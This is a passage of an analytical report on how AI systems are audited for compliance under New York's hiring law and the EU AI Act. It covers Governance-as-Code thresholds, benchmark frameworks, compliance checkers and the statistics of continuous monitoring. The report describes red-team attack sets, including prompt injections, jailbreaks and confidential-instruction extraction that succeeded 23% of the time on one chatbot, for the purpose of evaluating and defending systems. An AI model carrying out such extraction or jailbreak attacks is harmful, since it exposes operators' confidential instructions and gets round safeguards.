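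Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise against publication because a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. The researchers argue that a federal case could cost much more, but the settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000. Their argument therefore depends largely on how seldom the city imposes fines, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

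In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and identified at least 17 possible breaches, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, a web page by the vendor AI Audits USA.

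This is the best evidence for the critics. Both teams examined the same companies, so the gap between 1 and 17 probably reflects how carefully each team looked, and more frequent audits would not have closed it. But the evidence only covers enforcement in one city, and the same problem would have weakened any kind of audit.

The law has still had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it has stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it uses them elsewhere. The city has also accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt, whose company sells these audits, tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Illinois has gone further than requiring publication. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, so an enforcer can act on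 the discrimination itself and not only on a missing document.

Continuous evidence could make enforcement cheaper. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and copying their numbers into a common format. They recommend that employers register a compliant audit before using a tool, and that each audit be filed in a machine-readable form in a central public collection. A script could then list every tool whose latest audit was more than a year old or excluded most applicants, and a small agency could start by investigating those tools. The list would omit employers who had decided that the law did not cover them, and the agency would still have to be willing to fine the others.

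## Can a legal requirement be turned into a pass mark?

New York's hiring law at least specifies which ratio an auditor must calculate. Most requirements in the EU's AI Act name a quality a system must have, but not how to measure it or how much is enough. Software developers often struggle with such rules. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review of regulatory compliance research by Kosenkov and others. Of the 255 studies in the review that reported a challenge, 96 named the abstractness of the rules.

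Several research groups have nevertheless written tests for the Act that attach numbers to many of its requirements. To set each number, they had to make decisions that the lawmakers left open. Those decisions matter little for checking whether a log exists, but a great deal for judging whether a person's oversight of a system is effective.

### What "appropriate" robustness could mean

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Researchers disagree about what "robustness" covers, and someone has to decide before anyone can test for it.

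*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) treats robustness mainly as consistency. It checks whether a language model still answers general-knowledge questions correctly when they are misspelled, paraphrased or written in dialect, and whether the model contradicts itself. It tests resistance to attacks separately, under cybersecurity. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) builds its robustness test almost entirely from attacks, including prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and deceptive questions about the system's field. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest list, which adds heavy loads, deliberately introduced faults, backup components and handover to a human operator.

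A chatbot might handle spelling mistakes perfectly but reveal its confidential instructions to anyone who asks cleverly. It would do well on Guldimann and colleagues' robustness test and badly on Paul and Nandy's. The Act would still cover this weakness, because Article 15 includes cybersecurity, but a reader who saw only "robustness: 95%" could not tell which ability had been tested.

After settling what a legal requirement means, the tester has to choose the test cases, set a threshold and decide what happens when the system misses it. Paul and Nandy work through all of these steps for a requirement.

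### Rules that run before each release

Governance-as-Code is a set of 43 pass-or-fail criteria for generative AI. The criteria run in the company's deployment pipeline, the automated steps between a developer's change and its release. Paul and Nandy write them in Rego, a language for policies that a computer can evaluate, and an open-source program called Open Policy Agent checks the system's current state against them. Each run leaves a record of the result, labelled with the relevant article of the Act.

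| Module | Criteria | Articles | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | The underlying model's developer has published a machine-readable summary of its training data |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | A change in the system's reference documents has led to a new assessment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | The system withstands a large enough share of a set of attacks |
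| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | The framing of answers does not vary with the user's demographic group |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | The records are complete, and nobody can alter them unnoticed |

The data lineage and risk registry modules run before deployment. Robustness testing and output monitoring determine whether the new version may be released, and the remaining two modules run while the system is in use.

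The data-lineage rules follow the Act's division of duties between companies. If the bank from the earlier example used Governance-as-Code, it would check that the developer of its licensed language model had published the required summary, but it would not have to document the data behind that model. It would document the parts it controls, such as its own training examples and its store of lending rules.

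The risk registry would also have caught the bank's change in May. It watches for five signals that the last assessment may be out of date:

- the system's outputs over the past 24 hours differ statistically from earlier ones;
- the reference documents no longer match the digital fingerprint taken at the last assessment;
- someone has edited the prompt template, the standing instructions that the model receives;
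- someone has changed an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour;
- monthly tests reveal an ability that the model did not have before.

The response depends on the signal's tier. In the lowest tier, software repeats the robustness tests within 4 hours. In the middle tier, people also review the risks within 48 hours. A new ability leads to a full conformity assessment.

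A fingerprint changes with any edit, even a corrected comma, so a system whose documents change every day would need new tests every day. Software can run tests that often. The full set of pre-deployment checks took about 45 minutes on the chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied. Daily manual reviews would be much harder to sustain, so a company would probably have to set the software to ignore some edits, and the Act also leaves open which ones.

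### The larger of two numbers

To set the pass mark for robustness, Paul and Nandy use a formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the pass rate that the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest fall from that rate that the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, which the provider takes from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists.

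Paul and Nandy publish no values for these inputs, so the following numbers are hypothetical. A provider claims that its chatbot withstands 96% of attacks, accepts a loss of 3 points and adopts a floor of 90%. The baseline minus the tolerance is 93%, which is higher than the floor, so the threshold is 93%. If the next version withstands 188 of 200 attacks (94%), the provider can release it. If it withstands 184 (92%), the pipeline blocks it.

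The pipeline's rule also checks that the declared threshold is no lower than the floor. A threshold that comes from the formula always passes, but the check would catch a lower number typed in by hand. All three inputs go into the evidence record with their sources, so an auditor can dispute them. This is an improvement on the 0.5% limit for leaked personal data in ETSI's example, which rested on little more than the engineers' view that the risk was acceptable.

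However, the formula favours providers that make modest claims. A competitor that claims only 92% would have a threshold of 90% under the same tolerance and floor. If both chatbots withstood 91% of attacks, the competitor's would pass and the more ambitious provider's would fail. The baseline therefore mainly tests whether a system still does what its provider promised, and only the floor addresses whether the level of performance is appropriate.

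The floor is also the hardest input to find. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, a framework for evaluating language models, as one possible source. But a score depends on its test cases, so scoring 90% on someone else's questions doesn't show that a model can withstand 90% of the attacks in the provider's own collection.

A provider can also change the result by changing the collection of attacks. A chatbot that withstands 180 of 200 attacks scores 90% and misses the 93% threshold. If the provider adds 100 outdated attacks that no longer work on any model, the score becomes 280 out of 300, or 93.3%, and the chatbot passes without improving. Paul and Nandy require separate results for each type of attack, which would help an auditor notice this.

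### Eight stand-ins for biased framing

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". In a system that approves or refuses loans, an analyst can count approvals. A system that gives advice in free text may treat people differently only in how it frames the advice, for example by stressing danger to women and opportunity to men. Paul and Nandy replace "framing" with eight features that software can measure:

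| Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Favourability of the recommendation | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
| Framing of risk | Ratio of words about caution to words about opportunity |
| Certainty | Frequency of hedging words such as "may" and "might" |
| Strength of the recommendation | Number of direct instructions |
| Difficulty of the language | School grade level needed to read the text |
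| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualifications | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Use of numbers | How many explicit figures the answer contains |

The software sends the same request many times and varies one detail about the user, such as age band, income bracket, nationality or implied gender. It measures the eight features in every answer and tests whether any differs between groups by more than chance would explain. It corrects for multiple testing, since running eight tests raises the risk of a false alarm. The system passes if no feature shows a significant difference.

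Because the users are invented, the company doesn't need personal data about its customers, as it would if it looked for bias in real decisions. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 extended the legal basis for processing such data in some cases.

The translation changes the requirement in several ways. Article 10 covers the data used to build a system, whereas this test checks what the system writes. The output is arguably closer to what users care about, but a provider could pass the test without ever examining its data.

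The features can also miss bias. If a chatbot recommended savings accounts to women and shares to men, but used the same tone, certainty and number of figures for both, all eight measurements could be equal. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that these stand-ins will miss biases they do not measure.

The opposite error is also possible. A good pension adviser should discuss risk differently with a 30-year-old and a 64-year-old, but the test would count this as a failure. Someone has to decide which differences are justified, which was the original legal question.

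Finally, the result depends on how many requests the provider tests. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of requests from one group and 16% from another. With 100 requests per group, the difference is not statistically significant, so the chatbot passes. With 1,000 per group, the same difference is significant and the chatbot fails. A provider could therefore pass by testing less, unless the rule also sets a minimum number of requests.

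### Two case studies

Paul and Nandy tried the method on two systems in use at companies and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers.

The first system was a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and falls under the Act's high-risk category for assessing creditworthiness. It answers 12,000 queries a day from a store of 84,000 documents. The manual audit had confirmed eight problems, and Governance-as-Code reproduced all eight:

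- The team rebuilt the document store without reassessing the system. After three rebuilds, the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%.
- It had changed the prompt template three times without a compliance review.
- It did not log the setting that controls how random each answer is, so nobody could explain why two identical questions received contradictory advice.
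- It could not name a source for a third of the 42,000 examples used to train the model for this task.
- Its register of 14 risks did not mention the model's new ability to reason through regulations in several steps.
- Its staff reviewed too few answers each day.
- It had never tested the chatbot against attacks. In a set of 200, 23% of attempts extracted the system's confidential instructions and 8% produced prohibited advice.
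- It had never tested for bias. Three of the eight framing features varied significantly with the user's implied demographic group.

In all eight findings, the team had failed to do something, record it or do it often enough. Software is good at detecting a missing log or a review that never took place, so the perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. The score provides little evidence about how well the pipeline handles borderline cases.

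The one finding that depended on the threshold formula is hard to check. Paul and Nandy write that both attack rates "exceeded" the threshold, but they define the threshold as a minimum pass rate, which a failing system would fall below. The attack rates correspond to pass rates of 77% and 92%. Both would miss the hypothetical threshold of 93%, but if the provider had claimed a baseline of 94%, the threshold would have been 91% and the second result would have passed. The baseline the chatbot could have had is also unclear, since nobody had tested it this way before.

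The second system generates 3,500 marketing texts a day. Governance-as-Code again reproduced all four of the manual audit's findings. The texts carried no machine-readable mark identifying them as AI-generated, and descriptions of beauty products differed between demographic groups on two of the eight features. The company had kept no record of which products and contexts dominated the texts used to train the system's brand voice. The safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of outputs that were technically true but misleading.

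Only the missing mark was clearly a breach of the Act. Paul and Nandy classify the generator as a limited-risk system, subject mainly to transparency duties. They attribute the other three findings to Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems. These findings may be useful to the company, but they show how easily automated criteria can apply a law beyond its scope.

On the chatbot, the manual audit took 72 hours of work and Governance-as-Code took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged. The 75% saving therefore came mostly from automating the collection of evidence, and people still had to interpret it. Paul and Nandy do not say whether the 18 hours include adapting the rules and choosing the thresholds, and they give no hours for the marketing system.

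The comparison also covers only two systems, and both the software and the manual audit relied on an interpretation of the law that no court or regulator has confirmed. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this. The software missed none of the known problems, but they do not report how many of the failures it flagged were false alarms, so it is unclear how much time it wasted. They also do not report a blind comparison. If the people who configured the rules already knew the audit's findings, reproducing them would have been much easier. A stronger test would fix the rules first, have a separate team audit the same system, and count what each found that the other missed.

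### Other translations of the same law

COMPL-AI, a framework by Guldimann and colleagues, was an early attempt to cover the whole Act. It derives 18 technical requirements for language models and links them to 27 benchmarks. The 12 models in its trial date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the trial also showed which requirements were hard to test.

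Guldimann and colleagues found no usable test for explainability, or for corrigibility, which they take to mean how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results. They derived no requirement from the principle of human oversight, because oversight depends on the people and software around the model. For interpretability, they measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful to know, but users of a well-calibrated model may still not know how it reached an answer.

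Some of the tests that Guldimann and colleagues found could not distinguish between the models. Every model had a perfect score for privacy because the benchmark could not detect any memorised personal data. They attribute the perfect scores to the benchmark's limits, since they had no access to most models' training data. Every model scored zero for traceability because none had a built-in watermark.

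Guldimann and colleagues then averaged the scores, arguing that the Act does not rank its requirements. But the lack of a ranking does not mean that a good result on one requirement can make up for a bad result on another. A model that scores 1 for privacy and 0 for traceability averages 0.5, but its provider has still failed to meet one of the two duties. The researchers themselves conclude that nobody can turn the scores into verdicts on compliance until there are concrete standards.

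The French bank BNP Paribas now uses COMPL-AI's requirements in a dashboard for staff who approve AI systems. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks can measure 12 of the 18 requirements. The dashboard covers one more by measuring the energy each test run uses, and leaves the other five to human reviewers or signed forms. It sorts scores into bands with cutoffs at 0.40 and 0.70, which the paper describes as policy choices rather than properties of the Act.

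Their trial on four models shows how a headline score can hide problems with the checks behind it. The dashboard combines four security-related requirements into a "Trust Factor" out of 100. All four models scored 1.000 for robustness because a simple substitute check ran in place of the proper one. They all scored 0.728 for privacy because the privacy check scans a fixed set of artificial documents instead of testing the model. These two constant scores make up 40% of the Trust Factor. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4, but would have scored 58.0 without the substitute robustness check. The dashboard marks the substitute in its detailed table, where a careful reviewer can find it, but the headline figure doesn't show it.

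Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cover more of the Act by relying less on numerical measurements. They divide the law into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and list 66 ways of checking compliance with them. They classify each as a test, which measures how the system behaves, or a control, which checks procedures, documents and safeguards. By a count of their tables, 13 are tests and 53 are controls. Human oversight has seven controls and no tests.

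Even some of the tests only check whether someone has done the testing. Under the entry on adversarial testing, for instance, the assessor examines whether the provider carries it out. When the researchers applied the list to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer, they recorded that the team had tried artificial attacks on it, but did not specify how many the software had to detect. A provider could use this list to organise its evidence, but would still need to decide what counts as good enough.

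Some of the same researchers have since argued that nobody can decide this in advance for every system. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes software for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before releasing them. Because systems, sectors and risks differ, the software lets the people involved choose tests for each case from a catalogue, which had ten tools at the time of the paper.

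They tried part of it on an assistant that an Italian startup had built to help companies write data protection assessments. An attack benchmark exposed weaknesses, the startup added safeguards, and a second run went better. The benchmark was useful without a legal pass mark because the startup only needed to know that it had a problem and whether the safeguards had helped. However, technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently. The pilot covered only the parts of the software that combine and report results, so it offers no evidence about the rest of the process.

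### Compliance checkers

Companies without spare lawyers or engineers may turn to an online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, selected from 45. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analysed technical material. The researchers wrote six scenarios, including software that screens job applicants, a shop's chatbot and an email spam filter, and ran each through all eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

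Most of the tools help a company work out which rules apply to it. Ten of the 12 covered the Act's prohibited practices and its definition of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Tao and colleagues suggest that a few questions are enough to classify a system, while those articles require evidence about data, logs, testing and oversight.

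None of the tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One classified a system as prohibited if the user said it used "real-time biometric identification", although the ban concerns law enforcement in public places. A chatbot based on ChatGPT wrongly classified a system as prohibited using GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk using GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed a wrong answer after the user objected. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but an answer that a company cannot reproduce will be hard to use as audit evidence.

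The reports were also vague. On average, about 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Tao and colleagues counted these hedges automatically. Some of the caution was probably justified because the tools lacked the necessary facts, but the reports often did not include which missing fact would settle the matter. The researchers conclude that companies should use the current tools for early orientation and not as evidence of compliance.

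A language model that read a provider's full documentation might do better than a questionnaire. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) provides 120 extracts from the documentation of fictional high-risk systems for testing this.

### What software can decide

The requirements differ in how much a measurement can settle. The table below sorts some common ones according to the evidence above.

| Requirement | What software can establish | What a person still has to judge |
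|---|---|---|
| Logging | Whether records exist, contain the required fields and remain unaltered | Whether the provider chose the right events to log |
| Marking AI-generated content | Whether each output carries a readable mark | Very little, once someone has specified the mark |
| Robustness | How many of a set of attacks the system withstands | Whether the attacks are realistic and the result is good enough for this use |
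| Absence of bias | How much results differ between groups | Which groups to compare, and whether a difference is justified |
| Risk management | Whether the provider has recorded each risk and reviewed it on time | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Human oversight | Whether someone approved each action, and how quickly | Whether that person understood the case and could have refused |

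Software can decide the first two requirements almost alone. It can confirm that every log entry from the past year is present, and an auditor has no reason to repeat the work by hand. For robustness and bias, software informs the decision. An auditor who knows that a chatbot withstood 184 of 200 attacks has much better evidence than one who has only read the provider's policy, but still has to consider which 16 attacks succeeded, because disclosing customers' bank details is more serious than replying rudely.

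Risk management and human oversight depend mainly on judgement. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. Under Governance-as-Code, an irreversible action must wait for someone's approval, and a program can easily check for that approval. But if one employee approves 400 of these actions in an hour, or one every nine seconds, the log is complete and the check passes even though the employee can hardly have read the cases.

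The company could collect better measurements by recording how long each review takes and how often reviewers reject a recommendation. It could also insert cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. An auditor would learn far more from a result such as 12 out of 20 than from the approval log. Someone would still have to decide whether catching 60% of errors is effective oversight, and the answer might differ between a system that sorts job applications and one that controls a power station.

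Proportionality is even harder to turn into a pass mark. The bank could measure how much its new rule on breaks in employment improves its predictions of who will repay, and how many more women it refuses as a result. But whether the improvement justifies the harm is a legal and moral question. Courts answer it case by case, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue about equality law.

### Waiting for standards

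Harmonised standards could settle some of these decisions instead of leaving them to the provider. Paul and Nandy designed their formula so that a standard could supply the floor, and updating the number would only mean changing a settings file. Guldimann and colleagues asked for standards that specify how to run the tests and interpret the results.

The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI covers quality management. It can help an auditor check that a company has a procedure for testing robustness, but it does not set a pass mark. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal now lists the standard as EN 18286:2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. One of the unfinished standards, prEN 18228, will cover risk management.

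On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open. If a standard did contain numerical limits, the committee that wrote it would decide for the whole EU market how often a system may fail or how unequally it may treat people. For now, each provider sets those limits for its own system, and an auditor has to ask why it chose them.

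## Are repeated automated measurements accurate enough?

Even when everyone accepts a limit, a measurement can put a system on the wrong side of it. The sample may happen to contain few failures, or the software that looks for failures may miss some and report others that aren't there. Running many checks also produces false alarms. Statisticians can estimate these errors and partly correct for them. With these estimates and corrections, repeated measurements are usually accurate enough to identify a system far over its limit. Measuring a system close to its limit requires much larger samples. Any check scored by a language model also needs regular comparison with human judgement.

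### Three leaks in a thousand outputs

In ETSI's example of a customer support assistant, a scanner found personal data in 0.3% of outputs, below the limit of 0.5%. If the company had checked 1,000 outputs and found 3 leaks, another 1,000 outputs from the same assistant might contain 1 leak or 6. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of samples. The table uses Wilson's method, which suits small percentages.

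| Leaks found | Outputs checked | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| 15 | 5,000 | 0.3% | 0.18% to 0.49% |
| 60 | 20,000 | 0.3% | 0.23% to 0.39% |

With 1,000 outputs, the true rate could easily be above the limit, but with 5,000 the whole interval is just below it. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many outputs. The company could reach 5,000 by combining five weekly checks of 1,000, provided the assistant didn't change during those weeks.

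Simply comparing the measured rate with the threshold does not account for all this. An assistant whose true leak rate is 0.6% has about a 45% chance of showing 5 or fewer leaks in 1,000 outputs, and so of passing even though it exceeds the 0.5% limit. The company could be stricter and require the upper end of the interval to be below 0.5%. But an assistant would then pass only if it showed no leaks in 1,000 outputs, and one with a true rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, would fail 63% of the time. Reducing both the chance of passing a bad assistant and the chance of failing a good one requires a larger sample.

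### When the detector makes mistakes

The intervals above assume that the scanner is always right. Two numbers describe how often it is wrong. The detection rate is the share of real leaks that it finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean outputs that it wrongly flags. Anyone who knows both can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

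Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that score outputs. Suppose 100,000 outputs contain 125 leaks. A scanner that detects 80% of leaks finds 100 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.2% of the 99,875 clean outputs, it raises 200 false alarms. In total it flags 300 outputs, or 0.3%, although the true leak rate is 0.125%.

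A different scanner might raise no false alarms but detect only half the leaks. If it reports 0.3%, the true rate is 0.6%. A reported 0.3% could therefore come from an assistant that leaks at a quarter of the permitted rate or from one that exceeds the limit.

The company has to estimate the scanner's two error rates by running it on outputs that people have already labelled, and these estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that also accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose the first scanner caught 160 of 200 known leaks, wrongly flagged 2 of 1,000 clean outputs, and then flagged 15 of 5,000 new outputs. The paper's formula puts the true leak rate between 0 and about 0.52%, so the upper end is again above the limit.

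About four-fifths of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because two errors are too few to estimate it precisely. The company would therefore gain more from labelling additional clean outputs than from collecting more leaks or running a larger test. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small sample first, about ten outputs of each kind, and using the errors found there to decide where further labels would help most.

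The correction becomes unstable when the detector is poor. If a scanner flags 30% of leaks and 25% of clean outputs, the formula divides by 0.05, so a change of 1 point in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and notes that anyone who reuses error rates from an old model on a new one assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes on both.

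### Forty checks every night

An auditor may set a check to raise an alarm only when the result would be unlikely for a system that meets its requirement. At the conventional 5% level, such a system still sets off the alarm 5% of the time. If a company runs 40 independent checks at this level every night on a system that meets every requirement, it will get two false alarms a night on average. The chance of at least one on any given night is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

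The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the checks. Each of the 40 checks then uses a 0.125% threshold, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given night to at most 5%. However, each check also needs stronger evidence to flag a real fault, and a 5% chance per night still means about 18 nights with a false alarm over a year of nightly runs.

Repeatedly analysing the same growing set of data causes a similar problem. An auditor might rerun an ordinary significance test after every new output and stop as soon as the result is significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that this auditor is certain to find a "failure" eventually, even in a sound system. Ordinary tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, but continuous auditing is meant to react when the data look bad.

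### Tests that allow constant looking

Some statistical tests stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one in terms of an imaginary gambler who bets that a system is unfair. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes some of it on each new result. If the system is fair, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large fortune is evidence of unfairness. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 when the system is fair is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check the fortune after every result and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

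The same idea works for the support assistant. The simplest version compares the permitted leak rate of 0.5% with a suspected rate of 1%:

- A leak is twice as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so each leak doubles the evidence.
- A clean output is slightly less likely at 1% (0.99 against 0.995), so each clean output reduces the evidence by about 0.5%.

If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If 5 of the first 90 outputs contain leaks, the evidence is 32 × 0.995⁸⁵, or about 21, which is enough to raise an alarm.

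A true rate of 1% usually takes longer to detect. The natural logarithm of the evidence then grows by an average of 0.00194 per output, and it has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing ln 20 by 0.00194 gives roughly 1,540 outputs. The actual average is about 1,670 because the last leak usually carries the evidence past 20. At 1,000 outputs a week, the company would discover the problem in under two weeks on average.

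In this simple version, about 138 clean outputs cancel the effect of one leak, so the evidence tends to grow only if the true leak rate is above about 0.72%. An assistant with a rate of 0.6% breaks the limit but would probably never set off the alarm. Chugg and colleagues avoid this problem by having the gambler adjust the bets according to earlier results, so the test eventually detects any lasting difference, although a small one can take a very long time.

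A period of good performance also delays detection of a later decline. If the assistant leaks at 0.3% for 5,000 outputs, the evidence typically falls to about 0.0000004. If an update then raises the rate to 1%, the evidence takes about 9,100 outputs to climb back to 20. That is nine weeks, whereas a new test would take less than two. Zhou and colleagues reduce this delay by dividing the initial stake among many possible starting dates, so that some of it is still unused when the system deteriorates. Restarting the test every month would also help, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

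Chugg and colleagues tested their betting test on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. They compared it with a conventional test repeated on each new batch of data. Without correction, the conventional test raised far too many false alarms. A version of the Bonferroni correction largely fixed this, but the corrected test was usually slower than the betting test to detect real unfairness. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test's false-alarm rate stayed within its intended limit, while the conventional test's rate sometimes exceeded its limit even with the correction.

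The bank from the earlier example allows a difference of 5 percentage points between men and women, so it wants an alarm only for larger differences. Chugg and colleagues handle this with two gamblers, one betting that men have an advantage of more than 5 points and the other that women do. Each raises an alarm at 40 instead of 20. The number of applications needed to detect a violation depends mainly on the square of its distance from the limit. A true difference of 6 points is 1 point over the limit and a difference of 9 is 4 points over, so the 6-point difference takes roughly 16 times as many applications to detect.

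### What the guarantee assumes

In the leak example, the guarantee about false alarms holds only if each new output from a system that meets its limit has at most a 0.5% chance of containing a leak, whatever the earlier outputs contained. Independent random samples satisfy this condition. But if the assistant copies one customer's phone number into 20 consecutive log entries, the evidence doubles 20 times and passes a million, although there was only one fault. The company would have to count those entries as one incident.

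The bank's nightly run of the same 2,000 applications wouldn't qualify for the betting test either, because the test needs new applications. Thirty runs can show that the system has changed, but they aren't a sample of 60,000 applicants. Chugg and colleagues show how to reweight data collected for another purpose, so the new applications don't have to be a simple random sample, but the auditor has to know roughly how likely each kind of case was to enter the data.

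The test's limit must also account for detector errors. If the true leak rate is exactly 0.5%, a scanner that detects 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.2% of clean outputs will flag about 0.6% of all outputs. A gambler betting against 0.5% would then have an unfair advantage and the false-alarm guarantee would no longer hold, so the test should use 0.6% as its limit.

These methods are still new to auditing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reported in April that nobody had yet used them to assess governance evidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses using them to monitor language models' outputs as they appear. This requires estimating the odds from a sample of earlier cases with known outcomes, so the guarantee itself holds only with high probability.

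### Many checks and chosen cases

Always-valid tests also need a correction when a company runs many of them. With 40 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the alarm line from 20 to 800. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, examine two other ways to combine the evidence, both of which keep the line at 20.

One way to combine the 40 values is to average them. Whenever a single value reaches 800, the average is at least 20, so averaging never raises the alarm later than Bonferroni and sometimes raises it earlier. Another way is to multiply the values, which is valid if the streams of data are independent and works well when many checks are slightly off. If every check has a value of only 1.2, the product is about 1,470. Multiplication does badly when only one check has a problem. If one value is 1,000 and the other 39 are 0.8, the product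 is about 0.17, while the average is nearly 26.

Bharti and colleagues combine the two methods in a test that works reasonably well in both situations. Its alarm means only that at least one check has a problem, so an auditor still has to find out which.

When an auditing agent searches for hard cases, the failure rate it finds is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues therefore test instead whether any sizeable group of cases falls below a minimum standard. They applied the method to an AI pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. When the minimum was set at 83%, an automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories and needed fewer notes to detect the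 failure than auditors with fixed sampling plans.

In simulations with a deliberately weakened model, auditors with fixed plans often missed the weak spot and passed the system. These passes were statistically valid only as claims about those particular audits. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failure wherever one exists. This is hard to prove for an auditing agent that invents its own conversations.

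### How many answers should people review?

People can review only a small sample of a busy system's answers. If 5% of answers are defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no defect is 0.95ⁿ, so a reviewer needs to read 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one defect.

Paul and Nandy report that the team behind their advisory chatbot reviewed 50 of its 12,000 answers each day. According to their software, this was "far short" of the number needed to detect a 5% quality deviation with 95% confidence, but they publish neither the formula nor the number. If the aim was to see at least one defect when 5% of answers are defective, 50 answers give a 92% chance, and the team was nine answers short of the 59 needed for 95%. Two days of reviews would raise the chance to more than 99%.

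Another possible aim was to estimate the share of defective answers to within 5 percentage points. That can take up to 385 answers, depending on the true share, so 50 could be far too few. The criticism may therefore be correct, but a reader can't tell without knowing which aim the software assumed.

Paul and Nandy also express the sample as 0.4% of the day's answers, which is the wrong measure. For a large system, the percentage hardly matters compared with the number of answers sampled, so a sample of 59 works as well for 12 million answers as for 12,000.

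The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they read. If they recognise 70%, they need to read 85 answers. It also applies only to fairly common defects; to have a 95% chance of seeing a defect that affects 0.5% of answers, the team would have to read 598. Finding a single defect doesn't prove that the rate is as high as 5%, because a system with a 1% defect rate will produce at least one defect in 45% of samples of 59 answers.

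### Automated judges and legal experts

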